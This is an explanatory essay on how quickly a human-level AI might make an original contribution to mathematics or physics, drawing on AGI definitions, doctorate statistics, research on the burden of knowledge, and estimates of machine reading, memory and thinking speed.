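# How quickly a human-level AI could contribute to mathematics and physics, and whether its first month would transform the world

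## What does the question mean, and when would the month begin?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system with the general mental abilities of a human being. Forecasters have long disagreed about how soon such a system would do original work in mathematics and physics, and whether its first month could transform the world. Some expect original work within weeks, since a machine can study around the clock at a speed no student could match. Others expect it to take years, or doubt that a burst of discoveries would change much outside the universities. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but a good part arises because people use the same words in different senses and nobody has managed to fix a starting date.

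### The terms

The journalist Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI’*, traces the term AGI to a 1997 conference paper by Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student, and to Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who came up with the same term independently in the early 2000s. Legg and his collaborators wanted a name that would distinguish the AI they hoped to build from programs that do only one thing, such as play chess. An AGI could learn chess from the rulebook and also draft a tenancy agreement.

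An expert-level contribution is a new result that specialists in the field would accept for publication. For example, Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that the model had already helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers when OpenAI released it in September 2026. Exam questions do not count, however hard, because somebody already knows the answers.

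Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It could last thirty years, or it could last two months if a system matched one competent physicist in January and outperformed every physics department on earth by March.

Finally, "transformative" means changing the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, which over several generations moved much of the population of the countries it reached from farms into towns and factories. A great proof can change what number theorists plan to work on without affecting wages or medicine, which would be a change within the field rather than a transformative one.

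AI could match human ability long before it transforms the world. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), treats capability, deployment and societal transformation as three stages that may happen on different timetables. It cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116, sixty-nine years later, for the full automation of labour.

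### An average adult or an expert?

"The general mental abilities of a human" does not specify which human. In March 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind, Legg among them, proposed comparing AI systems with a sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. As Kahn describes the proposal, a system would have to match the median person in ten faculties, such as reasoning, memory and learning. A team led by Dan Hendrycks and including Yoshua Bengio had earlier used a "well-educated adult" as its standard. On that team's scale GPT-5, OpenAI's best model of August 2025, scored 57%.

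Neither kind of adult can do research in physics. Most people with a secondary education could not follow the first page of a paper on quantum field theory, and an AI that exactly matched them could not either. It would start as a novice, and the forecast would depend on how fast it could learn. If the bar is instead the best experts in every field, the AI can contribute on its first day by definition, and the only remaining question is whether its first month would transform the world.

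OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which fits neither case well. Very little paid work consists of proving theorems, so a system could meet this standard without being able to produce new mathematics.

Actual systems complicate the question further because their abilities are too uneven to match either the novice or the universal expert. The DeepMind researchers call this profile "jagged" because current models beat most people at mathematics and factual recall but fall well behind average people at learning from experience and keeping long-term memories.

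### The case for weeks

The classic argument that a human-level AI would contribute quickly starts from the lower bar. A school-leaver becomes a physicist by reading, doing exercises, making mistakes and correcting them. A machine that learned the same way would take each step faster, forget less of what it had read, and never sleep. If the education takes a person ten years and the machine runs a hundred times as fast, the machine needs about 36 days. At a thousand times human speed it needs less than four, which leaves most of the month for research. If the machine then applied its new skill to its own design, the later weeks would yield more than the earlier ones, an idea the statistician I. J. Good made famous in 1965.

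The figures are only illustrations, but they make the four assumptions easy to see.

The calculation divides human learning time by a number that depends on the machine's speed and memory. Human learning time therefore has to be a fair measure of how much thinking an education contains, but some of those ten years may have been spent waiting for a supervisor's comments, say, or for an experiment to finish. If W is the time that faster thinking cannot shorten, L is the time spent reading and thinking, and s is the machine's speed relative to a person's, the whole education takes W + L/s. If one of the ten years is waiting, a machine working at a hundred times human speed shortens the other nine to 33 days, but the whole education still takes about thirteen months.

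The argument also assumes self-directed learning, without which the machine would never start its education. Nobody sets it a syllabus or marks its work, so it has to notice for itself what it has misunderstood and retain the correction. The remaining assumption is self-improvement, the only one the argument could partly do without, because a machine that never improved its own design might still finish its education in weeks.

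### Proposed starting dates

A clock needs a moment at which to start, and since the spring of 2025 several people have named one.

The economist Tyler Cowen dated the arrival of AGI to 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released its reasoning model o3. "I think it is AGI, seriously," he wrote in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025). As an informal test, he suggested asking the model a lot of questions and then considering how much smarter you had expected AGI to be. In a follow-up post, quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), he did not insist on calling o3 AGI, but he did insist that it beat people across a vast range of topics.

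The cognitive scientist Marcus replied a day later, in *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy*, that Cowen had engaged with none of the existing definitions and had not explained what o3 could do that earlier models could not. Marcus also pointed to tests in which o3 got only about 87% of a set of addition sums right. That complaint soon became outdated, but the one about the missing definition has held up better. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, took a position between the two, recorded by Willison (2025), calling o3 a "Jagged AGI" that was superhuman in enough areas to change how people work but unreliable enough that experts still had to check where it could be trusted.

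In his post declaring AGI, Cowen called it "not much of a social event per se". He expected people to take a long time to learn to use it, and did not expect share prices to move much. He could consistently claim that AGI had arrived and deny that its first month would be transformative.

The next date, 3 February 2026, has a fuller argument behind it. That day *Nature* published a comment by two philosophers and two researchers in computer science and linguistics. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) answers yes. Johnson, writing for the University of California, San Diego, where the four work, explains that they sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is the ability to hold an ordinary conversation. The second is expert ability, with gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is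 superhuman ability, with revolutionary discoveries. They argue that the leading models had already met the first two, and that it would be unfair to demand the third of a machine because hardly any human meets it.

Philosophers objected at once, in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin argued that good answers alone cannot establish intelligence, since a large enough look-up table could give the same answers without any intelligence. This matters less to a forecaster than to a philosopher of mind, because a correct new proof contributes to mathematics whatever produced it. Two other objections matter more to a forecaster. Will Conner thought it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals and pursuing them adaptively. According to the comment, however, a system can be intelligent and still speak only when consulted, like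 the oracle at Delphi. The other objection is that models need vastly more examples than children do. The comment's answer is that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

Both replies are reasonable defences of the word "intelligence", but they don't help decide when the month would begin. The classic argument depends on a machine that learns about as efficiently as a person and does so on its own initiative, and Chen and colleagues have removed both requirements from the definition. Someone can therefore fully accept their conclusion without having any reason to expect something remarkable within a month.

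Industry claims that AGI has arrived rest on looser standards. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, suggested that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI, because the company's model Claude codes about as well as the company's top engineers. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said "I think we've achieved AGI" in an interview that TechSpot dates to 22 March 2026. The interviewer had proposed an unusual test, whether an AI could build a company worth a billion dollars, and Huang added that the company need not stay that valuable. Kahn notes that in the same interview Huang put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

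Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to judge whether Astra qualified. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that the launch materials did not claim AGI. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI at best "an irrelevant marketing term" days before the briefing. Huang said outright that "AGI has arrived" in a post on X congratulating OpenAI, which The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival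 of AGI* reproduces. The business newsletter The Hornet places the post three days after the briefing. Huang had a commercial interest in the launch, and his post also mentioned the 100,000-plus Nvidia processors behind the model and the 400,000 still to come.

Astra's test results offer evidence for both sides. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of small game-like worlds without instructions. Human testers solve nearly all of them. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard rules, which erase that reasoning after every move. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, does not regard even the higher score as proof of AGI, because the worlds are closed and rule-bound. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step office work and so is closer to what OpenAI's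 charter describes.

Even if everyone agreed about Astra, the day the month began would be in some doubt. OpenAI held the model back for extra safety testing, then gave it to selected organisations, and later to paying customers. If the month starts when a system first runs inside the company, it may end before the public hears of the system.

### The objection from driving

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects all of these dates. At a summit in India in February 2026, he said that AGI was still years away and that language models would not lead to it, as Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports. He also dislikes the term, because he thinks humans are "extremely specialised" and only seem general to themselves.

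LeCun gave his best-known version of the objection on 22 November 2026, in reply to a larger claim than Brockman's. Two days earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Elon Musk responded that "undeniable superintelligence" had arrived, meaning intelligence far beyond the human kind. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes LeCun's reply that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice and the companies have billions of hours of training data. He added that robots can't come close to what an eight-year-old does without any training.

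Readers answered that the teenager has had 17 years of training and that driverless taxis already carry passengers. Both points are fair, and mathematicians do not need to drive to do their work. But LeCun's comparison weakens the classic argument's premise that the machine learns like a person. If a system needs billions of hours where a teenager needs twenty, then dividing the length of a human education by the machine's speed gives the wrong training time, at least for skills like driving. The comparison does not show whether the same handicap applies to learning physics from books.

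*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible, which would mean the month never begins. It also argues that rising benchmark scores are poor evidence that AGI is possible.

### Expertise came first

AI reached expert level in mathematics while people were still arguing about whether AGI existed. This differs from the order implied by the forecasting question, in which a machine first becomes generally intelligent, then specialises, and then makes discoveries. Even LeCun, who said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that current AI merely replays accumulated human knowledge, made an exception for mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

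*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes a "Levels of AGI" framework that separates depth, meaning performance on particular tasks, from breadth across many of them. The reversal is less surprising given this distinction, because definitions of AGI mostly require breadth, while proving a theorem requires depth in one area, which developers can train for without first developing a model's other abilities. The Tribune lists Astra's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems, as 98%, more than twice its score on office workflows. Nobody has built the novice of the classic argument, which would have an ordinary adult's even spread of abilities and still need its whole education.

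The interval between AGI and expert mathematics therefore depends on which date for AGI is used, and it could even be negative. The Riemann proof, which was not the first expert-level result but is the hardest to dispute, came nineteen months after Cowen's date, nine and a half months after the *Nature* comment and eleven weeks after Brockman's briefing. By LeCun's reckoning, it came before AGI.

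## How long does a person take to make a first contribution to mathematics or physics?

The classic argument's round figure of ten years for an education is close to the actual time. An American who earns a doctorate in mathematics typically does so at 29, about eleven years after finishing high school.

### The doctorate as a marker

The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, in *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients*, counts 921 people who earned a doctorate in mathematics in 2024, excluding applied mathematics and statistics. Their median age was 29.0, and their median time in the doctoral program was 5.8 years. With applied mathematics and statistics included, the median age was 29.3 and the median time was 5.3 years. The center's *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate* gives a median of 5.7 years for the physical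 sciences, which include chemistry as well as physics.

Very few people finish much earlier. The centre's *Median age and age distribution of research doctorate recipients* shows that 1.5% of the 2024 graduates in mathematics and statistics were 25 or younger, and 0.8% of those in the physical sciences. This is partly due to university timetables, since even a brilliant student usually has to spend as many years in school as everyone else.

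The doctorate is a fair marker of a first contribution because universities award it for original research and first papers tend to appear at about the same time. *Academic vs. Biological Age in Research on Academic Careers* (2021), a study of Polish scientists, makes the rough assumption that natural scientists first publish in the last years of the doctorate, at around 30. The match is closer in biology, where *Accelerating Scientific Publication in Biology* (2015) finds from doctoral students' records that those who published took six years on average to produce a first paper as lead author and graduated after 6.3 years.

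A doctorate is an imperfect marker of a first contribution. Some students publish in their second year, or before they have a first degree. Some theses contain a result that satisfies the examiners but that no journal would publish. Supervisors also tend to suggest the problem, which is one of the harder parts of research, so 5.8 years is the time to a supervised contribution. A major contribution takes longer. Physics laureates were 37.9 years old on average when they wrote their prize-winning papers, according to *A dataset of publication records for Nobel laureates*.

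### What 11,600 hours contain

Forty hours a week for fifty weeks is 2,000 hours a year, so 5.8 years comes to 11,600 hours. The official tables list only years, so any breakdown of those hours is an estimate, but a plausible timetable for a student gives a rough idea of the proportions.

If she teaches fifteen hours a week for thirty weeks a year over five years, teaching takes 2,250 hours, about a fifth of the total. If courses and exams fill the rest of her first two years, they take another 3,100 hours. The remaining 6,250 hours go to research, and in mathematics much of that time is spent on attempts that fail.

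Waiting adds more to calendar time than to the working hours in this budget, because a student whose supervisor is away for three weeks does other things in the meantime.

An AI could skip the teaching, which would reduce the total to 9,350 hours. It could not so easily skip the failed attempts, because researchers learn from them which methods work on which problems. An AI that started with the knowledge of an average school-leaver would need an undergraduate education first. Four years at the same rate would add 8,000 hours, bringing the total to a little over 17,000.

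### Is it taking longer than it used to?

The average age at which mathematicians first publish in a leading journal has risen significantly since the 1950s. Brendel and Schweitzer (2019) found this in *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics* by following 48,851 researchers who published in ten top journals over 64 years, using birth years from public sources. The number of coauthors also rose significantly, as did the number of references in single-author articles.

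In the doctoral thesis *Die Last des Wissens* ("The Burden of Knowledge"), Brendel (2018) reports that the mean age at which people published their first mathematics article was 28.3 in 1950, in the early thirties during the 1960s, 35.4 in 2012 and 33.4 in 2013. The fitted trend rises by about one year per decade and flattens towards the end.

The drop of two years between 2012 and 2013 may be due to the small sample, because Brendel had ages for only 840 mathematicians. The thesis also leaves out anyone younger than 25 or older than 45 at their first article, and an author's first article in the chosen journals may not be their first anywhere.

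The time it takes to earn a doctorate in the United States does not show the same rise. In mathematics and statistics, the median time from bachelor's degree to doctorate was 7.0 years in 1974, 8.9 in 1994 and 7.0 again in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. In the physical sciences, it rose from 6.6 to 7.6 years and then fell to 6.7. So a longer doctorate does not explain why first papers in the best journals have come later since the 1970s, at least in the United States.

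In *Age and Great Invention* (2008), the economist Benjamin Jones collected the ages at which 547 Nobel laureates and 286 notable inventors did their most important work. The average age rose by about six years over the twentieth century, or by about eight after adjusting for changes in the mix of fields and countries.

An ageing population could produce such a rise by itself, since a country with more 50-year-old scientists will get more discoveries from 50-year-olds. Jones therefore modelled the two effects together. The chance that a given discovery comes from someone of age *a* is

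p(a)·x(a) / Σ p(a)·x(a),

where p(a) is the share of the population at that age, x(a) is the average creative potential of people at that age, and the sum runs over all ages. Census data supply p, so the ages of American laureates and inventors reveal how x has changed.

Ageing accounts for about three of the eight years, and a later start accounts for the other five. Jones estimates that these people became active in research at about 23 in 1900 and at about 31 in 2000, and that they did not make up for the later start in middle age or beyond.

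### More to learn, or other causes

Jones's explanation is that people must learn what earlier generations discovered before they can add to it, so each generation has more to learn. In a companion paper, *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008), he argues that researchers respond by studying for longer, specialising more narrowly and working in teams.

Jones used the two world wars to test whether training matters, by looking at future laureates who were between their first degree and their doctorate when war broke out. They finished the doctorate about two years late, which suggests that even exceptionally talented people had to make up the lost training. Those interrupted by the Second World War also made their great discoveries two to three years late, but the First World War had little effect on when the discoveries came.

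Early twentieth-century physics also suggests that newcomers contribute sooner when there is less to learn. The share of physics laureates who did their prize-winning work by age 30 rose to a peak of 31% in 1923, according to the Kellogg School of Management (2011), and then declined. The peak came while physicists were building quantum mechanics. Jones argues that students could reach the frontier quickly because the old theory had failed and the new one was still small. In *Age dynamics in scientific creativity* (2011), Jones and Weinberg add that the age of discovery in a field also varies with how much of its work is theoretical, and physics was unusually theoretical in those years. On either explanation, the time to a first contribution depends on the state of the field.

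The general rise has several rival explanations. One is that people study longer because they expect to live longer, but Jones points out that a ten-year-old in 1900 could already expect to live past 60, and few people make great discoveries after that. Another is that research now depends so heavily on grants that young scientists need more years to build a reputation. Economists rarely need large grants, though, and economics laureates have also been getting older. A third is that journals now require more data. *Accelerating Scientific Publication in Biology* found that biology students took 1.3 years longer to publish a first lead-author paper than students in the 1980s, and it links the delay to the amount of data a publication now has to contain. This explanation fits biology well and might also fit mathematics, where doctorates have stayed the same length while first papers in leading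 journals have come later.

Training time alone does not show whether the frontier of knowledge has moved further away, because people can respond to a growing body of knowledge by learning a smaller part of it. Jones writes this as E = bD, where E is the time in training, b is the breadth of expertise and D is the distance to the frontier. If E rises while b falls, D must have risen. He found both changes among American inventors, who were getting older at their first patent and moving between technical areas less often.

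Mathematicians have also become more specialized. In *The Specialization of Scientists*, Borjas and Doran divided mathematics and neighbouring subjects into 63 fields. Scientists who began publishing in the late 1940s contributed to about 3.8 of these fields over the next 30 years, while those who began in the late 1970s contributed to about 2.9. The average scientist in the earliest cohort took 18 years to reach a third field, compared with about 30 years for those who started between 1969 and 1980.

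A larger profession also encourages specialisation, but Borjas and Doran estimate that growth in numbers accounts for a narrowing of only 0.14 of a field. They do not settle what explains the rest, but list the burden of knowledge among the likely causes. The narrowing stopped around 1990, which they attribute to teamwork. On balance the burden looks real, though lately it has affected how narrowly researchers specialise more than how long they study.

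The cause of the delay matters for an AI. Einstein, whom Borjas and Doran quote, thought people specialise because the "assimilative power of the human intellect" is strictly limited. A machine that could absorb the literature faster would be less constrained by this limit. Its speed would not help if the delay came from journals requiring more data or from competition for space in them.

### Who gets that far

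All these figures describe researchers rather than average adults. American universities awarded 58,131 doctorates in 2024, including 2,004 in mathematics and statistics and 5,367 in the physical sciences, according to the centre's *Science and engineering research doctorate recipients*. A one-year age group in the United States has about four million people, so at the 2024 rate roughly 1.5% of them would earn a doctorate of any kind, and less than 0.2% would earn one in these two areas. The share among Americans is lower, because about half of the mathematics and statistics degrees went to people on temporary visas.

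The 5.8-year median therefore covers only people whom schools, universities and admissions committees had already selected several times. It also excludes everyone who started a doctorate and dropped out. Nobody knows what the median would be for randomly chosen adults, because it hasn't been tested.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, provides the closest thing to a measurement of talent. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, compared the scores of all 4,710 people who last competed between 1981 and 2000 with their later careers. Each extra point, out of a possible 42, was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Points on the harder problems were better predictors than points on the easier ones.

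The differences are much larger at the very top. A gold medallist with a doctorate in mathematics was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in the subject, as a typical graduate of a top-ten department. This ratio is based on very few people, because only 0.2% of the contestants, or about nine, won a Fields Medal.

Agarwal and Gaule use "talent" to mean problem-solving ability in the teenage years, whether it is inborn or comes from practice, and they do not claim that people need an olympiad medal to succeed. Circumstances also matter, since contestants from low-income countries later published 34% fewer mathematics papers than contestants from rich countries with the same score.

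### Would an average AI get there with more time?

An AI with exactly the abilities of an average adult might never publish a theorem, even with all the time it wanted. That depends on whether talent affects only how fast a person learns or also limits what they can eventually do.

If talent only determines how fast someone learns, more time can make up for less talent. An AI that learned a tenth as efficiently as a typical doctoral student would need 116,000 hours to make a first contribution instead of 11,600. A person who works 2,000 hours a year for forty years has only 80,000 hours, so someone who learned that slowly would retire without a result, and everyone would conclude that he lacked the ability. The AI could keep working for the full 116,000 hours and finish.

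If talent limits what a person can contribute, extra time won't help them get beyond that limit. Some arguments may require keeping more ideas in mind at once than an average adult can, however long they study. A machine with the same limit would fail at those arguments no matter how fast it ran.

A working life is too short to distinguish someone who is very slow from someone who can't do the work at all. The olympiad study doesn't distinguish them either, because its weakest contestants were already among the best young mathematicians in their countries. It shows that ability still matters near the top of the range but provides no direct evidence about the middle.

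Evidence from long careers weakly suggests that talent limits how productive a scientist can become, even with decades of experience. Kwiek and Szymula (2024) followed 324,463 late-career scientists for up to five decades and sorted them by how much they published. About 60% of the top performers stayed at the top and half of the bottom performers stayed at the bottom, while moves between the top and bottom groups were extremely rare. But early success also brings grants, good students and lighter teaching, which would keep the same people on top even if talent counted for little. The forecasting question is also only about making a first contribution, which every scientist in the sample had already done.

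Any limit that ability places on modest results may not be firm, because mathematicians routinely get round the limits of memory by writing things down and splitting a proof into lemmas small enough to check one by one. Someone of average ability with enormous patience might get a long way like that. But patience may not be enough to choose the right lemmas, since a hard theorem can be split in countless ways and nearly all of them lead nowhere. A system that could only try them in turn might need so many attempts that a hundredfold increase in speed would make no visible difference. A small extension of a known result offers far fewer ways to go wrong, so extra time would probably be enough for someone a little below the usual standard of a doctoral student. Whether it would be enough for an average adult, or an AI that matched one, remains a guess.

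## How much faster could a machine read, remember and think?

A student who works 2,000 hours a year averages about 167 hours a month. A machine that runs continuously works 720 hours in a 30-day month, so it can do more than four months of the student's work at the same thinking speed. Any further gain has to come from faster thinking, a better memory or more machines. Speed is the hardest of these to measure, and the most popular method is wrong.

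### Why clock speed misleads

The popular method compares the speeds of computer chips and brain cells. Synapses typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second. The clock in a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, ticks about a billion times a second, which is at least ten million times faster. If this ratio measured thinking speed, a machine would finish 11,600 hours of doctoral work in about four seconds.

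*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains that a useful step takes many clock ticks. Fetching a number from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30. Even the smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a language model, takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. One large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. To produce one token (a word or piece of a word), a large model must do about 200 of these in a row, because each needs the result of the one before. That adds up to 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second.

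In the discussion under the essay, an engineer who works on AI chips objected that a machine with a separate circuit for every connection in the model could run about a million times as fast as a brain. The engineer estimated that such a machine would need about 310,000 times as much silicon for GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. The reply was that signals would take too long to cross anything so large. The engineer thought splitting the machine into many chips would solve this, but agreed that nobody would build it, because slower chips that share their circuits earn more money from the same silicon.

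The essay was right about clock speed, but the limit of 50 tokens a second did not last long. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol could produce up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed, which implies a standard speed of a little over 50. The gain came from different hardware. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) explains that graphics processors spend much of their time moving the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, in and out of memory for every token. Cerebras makes chips as large as a whole silicon wafer and keeps the weights on them.

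Other fast modes offer smaller gains. GPT-6 Astra's fast mode generates tokens up to 8 times as fast as its standard mode (Harris, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, 2026). The figure for November's GPT-6.2 models is 4.5 (The Geek, *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*, 2026).

Much higher speeds may be possible. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* starts from a demonstration in which a smaller model wrote 1,500 tokens a second and finished a task in a second and a half. It lists ways to go further, such as shortening the model's reasoning, trimming the model itself or building its weights permanently into a chip. The paper's guess is that together these might eventually cut the time to a hundredth of a second, but nobody has combined them all.

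### How fast does a person think?

Serial speed is how fast one running copy of a system completes a chain of thought, compared with a person. Calculating it from tokens per second requires choosing a human rate for comparison. A fast typist writes about one word a second. People speak at about two and a half words a second and silently read ordinary prose at about four.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* uses a higher rate. This supplement to a 2025 scenario, in which AI overtakes human researchers during 2027, treats 230 tokens a second as roughly 20 times human thinking speed. That implies a person thinks at 11 or 12 tokens a second, which is faster than people normally talk.

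The table compares these rates with GPT-5.6 Sol, counting a token as three-quarters of a word.

| Human rate used for comparison | Standard mode (about 54 tokens a second) | Ultrafast mode (750 tokens a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast typing, 1 word a second | 40 times human speed | 560 times |
| Speech, 2.5 words a second | 16 times | 225 times |
| Silent reading, 4 words a second | 10 times | 140 times |
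| Thinking, as AI 2027 estimates it | 5 times | 65 times |

In its standard mode, the same model is therefore 5 or 40 times as fast as a person, depending on which human rate is used. None of these rates really measures thought, because a mathematician can think for an hour, write nothing and come away with the right idea, while a model may write thousands of words of reasoning that a person would have skipped.

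*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) measures a system's speed by how long it takes to finish tasks. It defines a coding system as 30 times as fast as a person if it finishes the same tasks in a thirtieth of the time, however fast it writes. The time taken to finish the work is also what matters for a doctorate.

AI models already answer exam questions very quickly. Er reports that GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, most of which call for a PhD in the subject, in 11 hours and 11 minutes, or about one every 16 seconds. If specialists needed half an hour for each question, they would take 1,250 hours, more than a hundred times as long. But this speed is a poor guide to how quickly a model could solve a problem that takes two years, because a model can be very quick at short tasks and still lose track during long ones.

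### Reading

Machines have a bigger advantage in reading than in writing. An adult who reads 240 words a minute needs 52 hours to read 750,000 words, or about a million tokens. A model writes tokens one after another but can read them largely in parallel, so it can read the same amount within minutes. If it takes three minutes, it reads about a thousand times as fast.

Models take longer to read longer texts, but how much longer depends on the model. Epoch AI measured the delay before a model's first word of output as the input grew. Each additional block of text added more delay than the one before for two GPT-5.6 models, but about the same delay each time for two Claude models.

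People read mathematics papers much more slowly than 240 words a minute, however. A student may spend a morning on one page, filling in steps the author left out and trying the theorem on an example. A machine has to do the same work to study the paper properly, and it does so by writing out its reasoning one token at a time. Its advantage in studying is therefore much closer to its advantage in serial speed than to its advantage in reading speed.

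### Memory

People can hold only about four unrelated items in mind at once. A model's nearest equivalent to this working memory is its context window, the text it can process at once. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* gives that model's window as 1,050,000 tokens, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a million for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Either window would hold several long textbooks.

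Earlier models often overlooked things in the middle of a long text, but newer models do so much less often. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model must reproduce a particular one of eight similar passages hidden in a long conversation. Willison reports that Astra scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of up to a million.

Finding a passage is easier than seeing how forty lemmas fit together, so the test is weak evidence that a model can do the latter. The comparison with four items is also a little unfair to people, because one item can be a whole theory that took a mathematician a year to learn. She can also spread her papers on a desk, and a context window is perhaps more like a huge desk than a huge working memory.

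At 750 tokens a second, a model that starts with an empty context window of 1,050,000 tokens fills it with its own reasoning in 23 minutes, compared with about five and a half hours at standard speed. In a month of nonstop work at the faster speed, it would write 1.9 billion tokens, enough to fill the window about 1,850 times. Each time, it would have to decide what to keep, make notes and clear the rest. If its weights were fixed, it would have only those notes to rely on, unlike a student, who remembers some of what she learned last year without trying.

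The machine starts far ahead in stored knowledge. Someone who read for eight hours every day for sixty years would read about 2.5 billion words. Developers train large models on trillions of words, and each trillion equals about four hundred such lifetimes of reading. A model's stored knowledge ends at a cutoff date, which for Astra was 30 April 2026, about four months before its release. It can get newer results only through its context window.

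### Fitting a doctorate into a month

A typical mathematics doctorate takes 11,600 hours and a month has 720, so a machine working without rest would need to run at about 16 times human speed to finish one in a month. It would need about 16 months at human speed and about 10 days at 50 times human speed, which would leave 20 days of the month for its own research.

If the machine starts with a school-leaver's knowledge, it needs another 8,000 hours for an undergraduate degree. If it starts with nothing, it also needs 14,000 hours of school, which is thirteen years at 180 six-hour days a year.

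| What the machine has to get through | Hours | Speed needed to finish in 30 days | Time at human speed, without rest | Time at 50 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 11,600 | 16 times human | 16 months | 10 days |
| First degree and doctorate | 19,600 | 27 times | 27 months | 16 days |
| School, first degree and doctorate | 33,600 | 47 times | 47 months | 28 days |

A machine running at 50 times human speed would finish within the month even if it started in kindergarten. If the hours a doctoral student spends teaching were left out, the speed needed for the first row would fall from 16 to 13 times human speed.

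AI 2027's measure of human thought gives the machine the smallest speed advantage, but even by that measure, the 750 tokens a second that OpenAI offered in August 2026 is already 65 times human speed. At that rate a doctorate would take a little over a week, compared with three to four months at the same model's standard speed. On this calculation the hardware is already fast enough, and whether the month is realistic depends on the calculation's assumptions.

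The calculation assumes that the machine learns as much from an hour of study as a person does. If it learned a tenth as much, the doctorate would take 97 days even at 50 times human speed. This learning efficiency is probably the least well-known number in the calculation.

### Work that faster thinking cannot shorten

Like the classic argument, the calculation also leaves out waiting. A formula named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl shows how far this limits the total gain. If a fraction f of a job cannot go any faster, and the rest goes s times as fast, the whole job goes

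1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

times as fast. Suppose that f is a tenth. If the rest goes 10 times as fast, the whole job goes 5.3 times as fast. At 50 times the gain is 8.5, and at 1,000 times it is 9.9. It never reaches 10, because the fixed tenth still takes as long as it always did.

If a tenth of a doctorate's 11,600 hours went to fixed work, which faster thinking can't shorten, that work alone would take 1,160 hours, or 48 days. The doctorate would then overrun the month even if the machine thought infinitely fast. To finish within the month at 50 times human speed, the machine could spend no more than about 500 hours on fixed work, and a single three-week wait for somebody's answer would take 504.

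A student would fill those weeks with other work. The machine could too, but at 50 times human speed it would need almost three years' worth. Such waits need not be common in pure mathematics, since most of the work is thinking and the machine can use a proof checker, software that verifies every step of a formal proof, instead of waiting for a referee. A thesis that depends on laboratory experiments would involve much more waiting.

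The same thing happens with the fast models already on sale. Er reports that Ultrafast mode finished the office tasks in a test called GDPval 5.6 times as fast as standard mode, although it can generate tokens up to 14 times as fast. If it generated tokens 14 times as fast throughout, the fixed part was between 11% and 12% of the original time by Amdahl's formula, close to the tenth in the example. The actual share may be smaller, because 14 is a maximum.

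Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that speed in tokens measures only how fast a model writes an answer once it has begun. The model also spends time processing its input, calling tools such as a search engine or a compiler, and waiting for other computers to respond.

According to OpenAI, its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and check the results the next morning. With Ultrafast mode, they can repeat this cycle several times in a working day. That is a large speedup, though probably less than fourteenfold.

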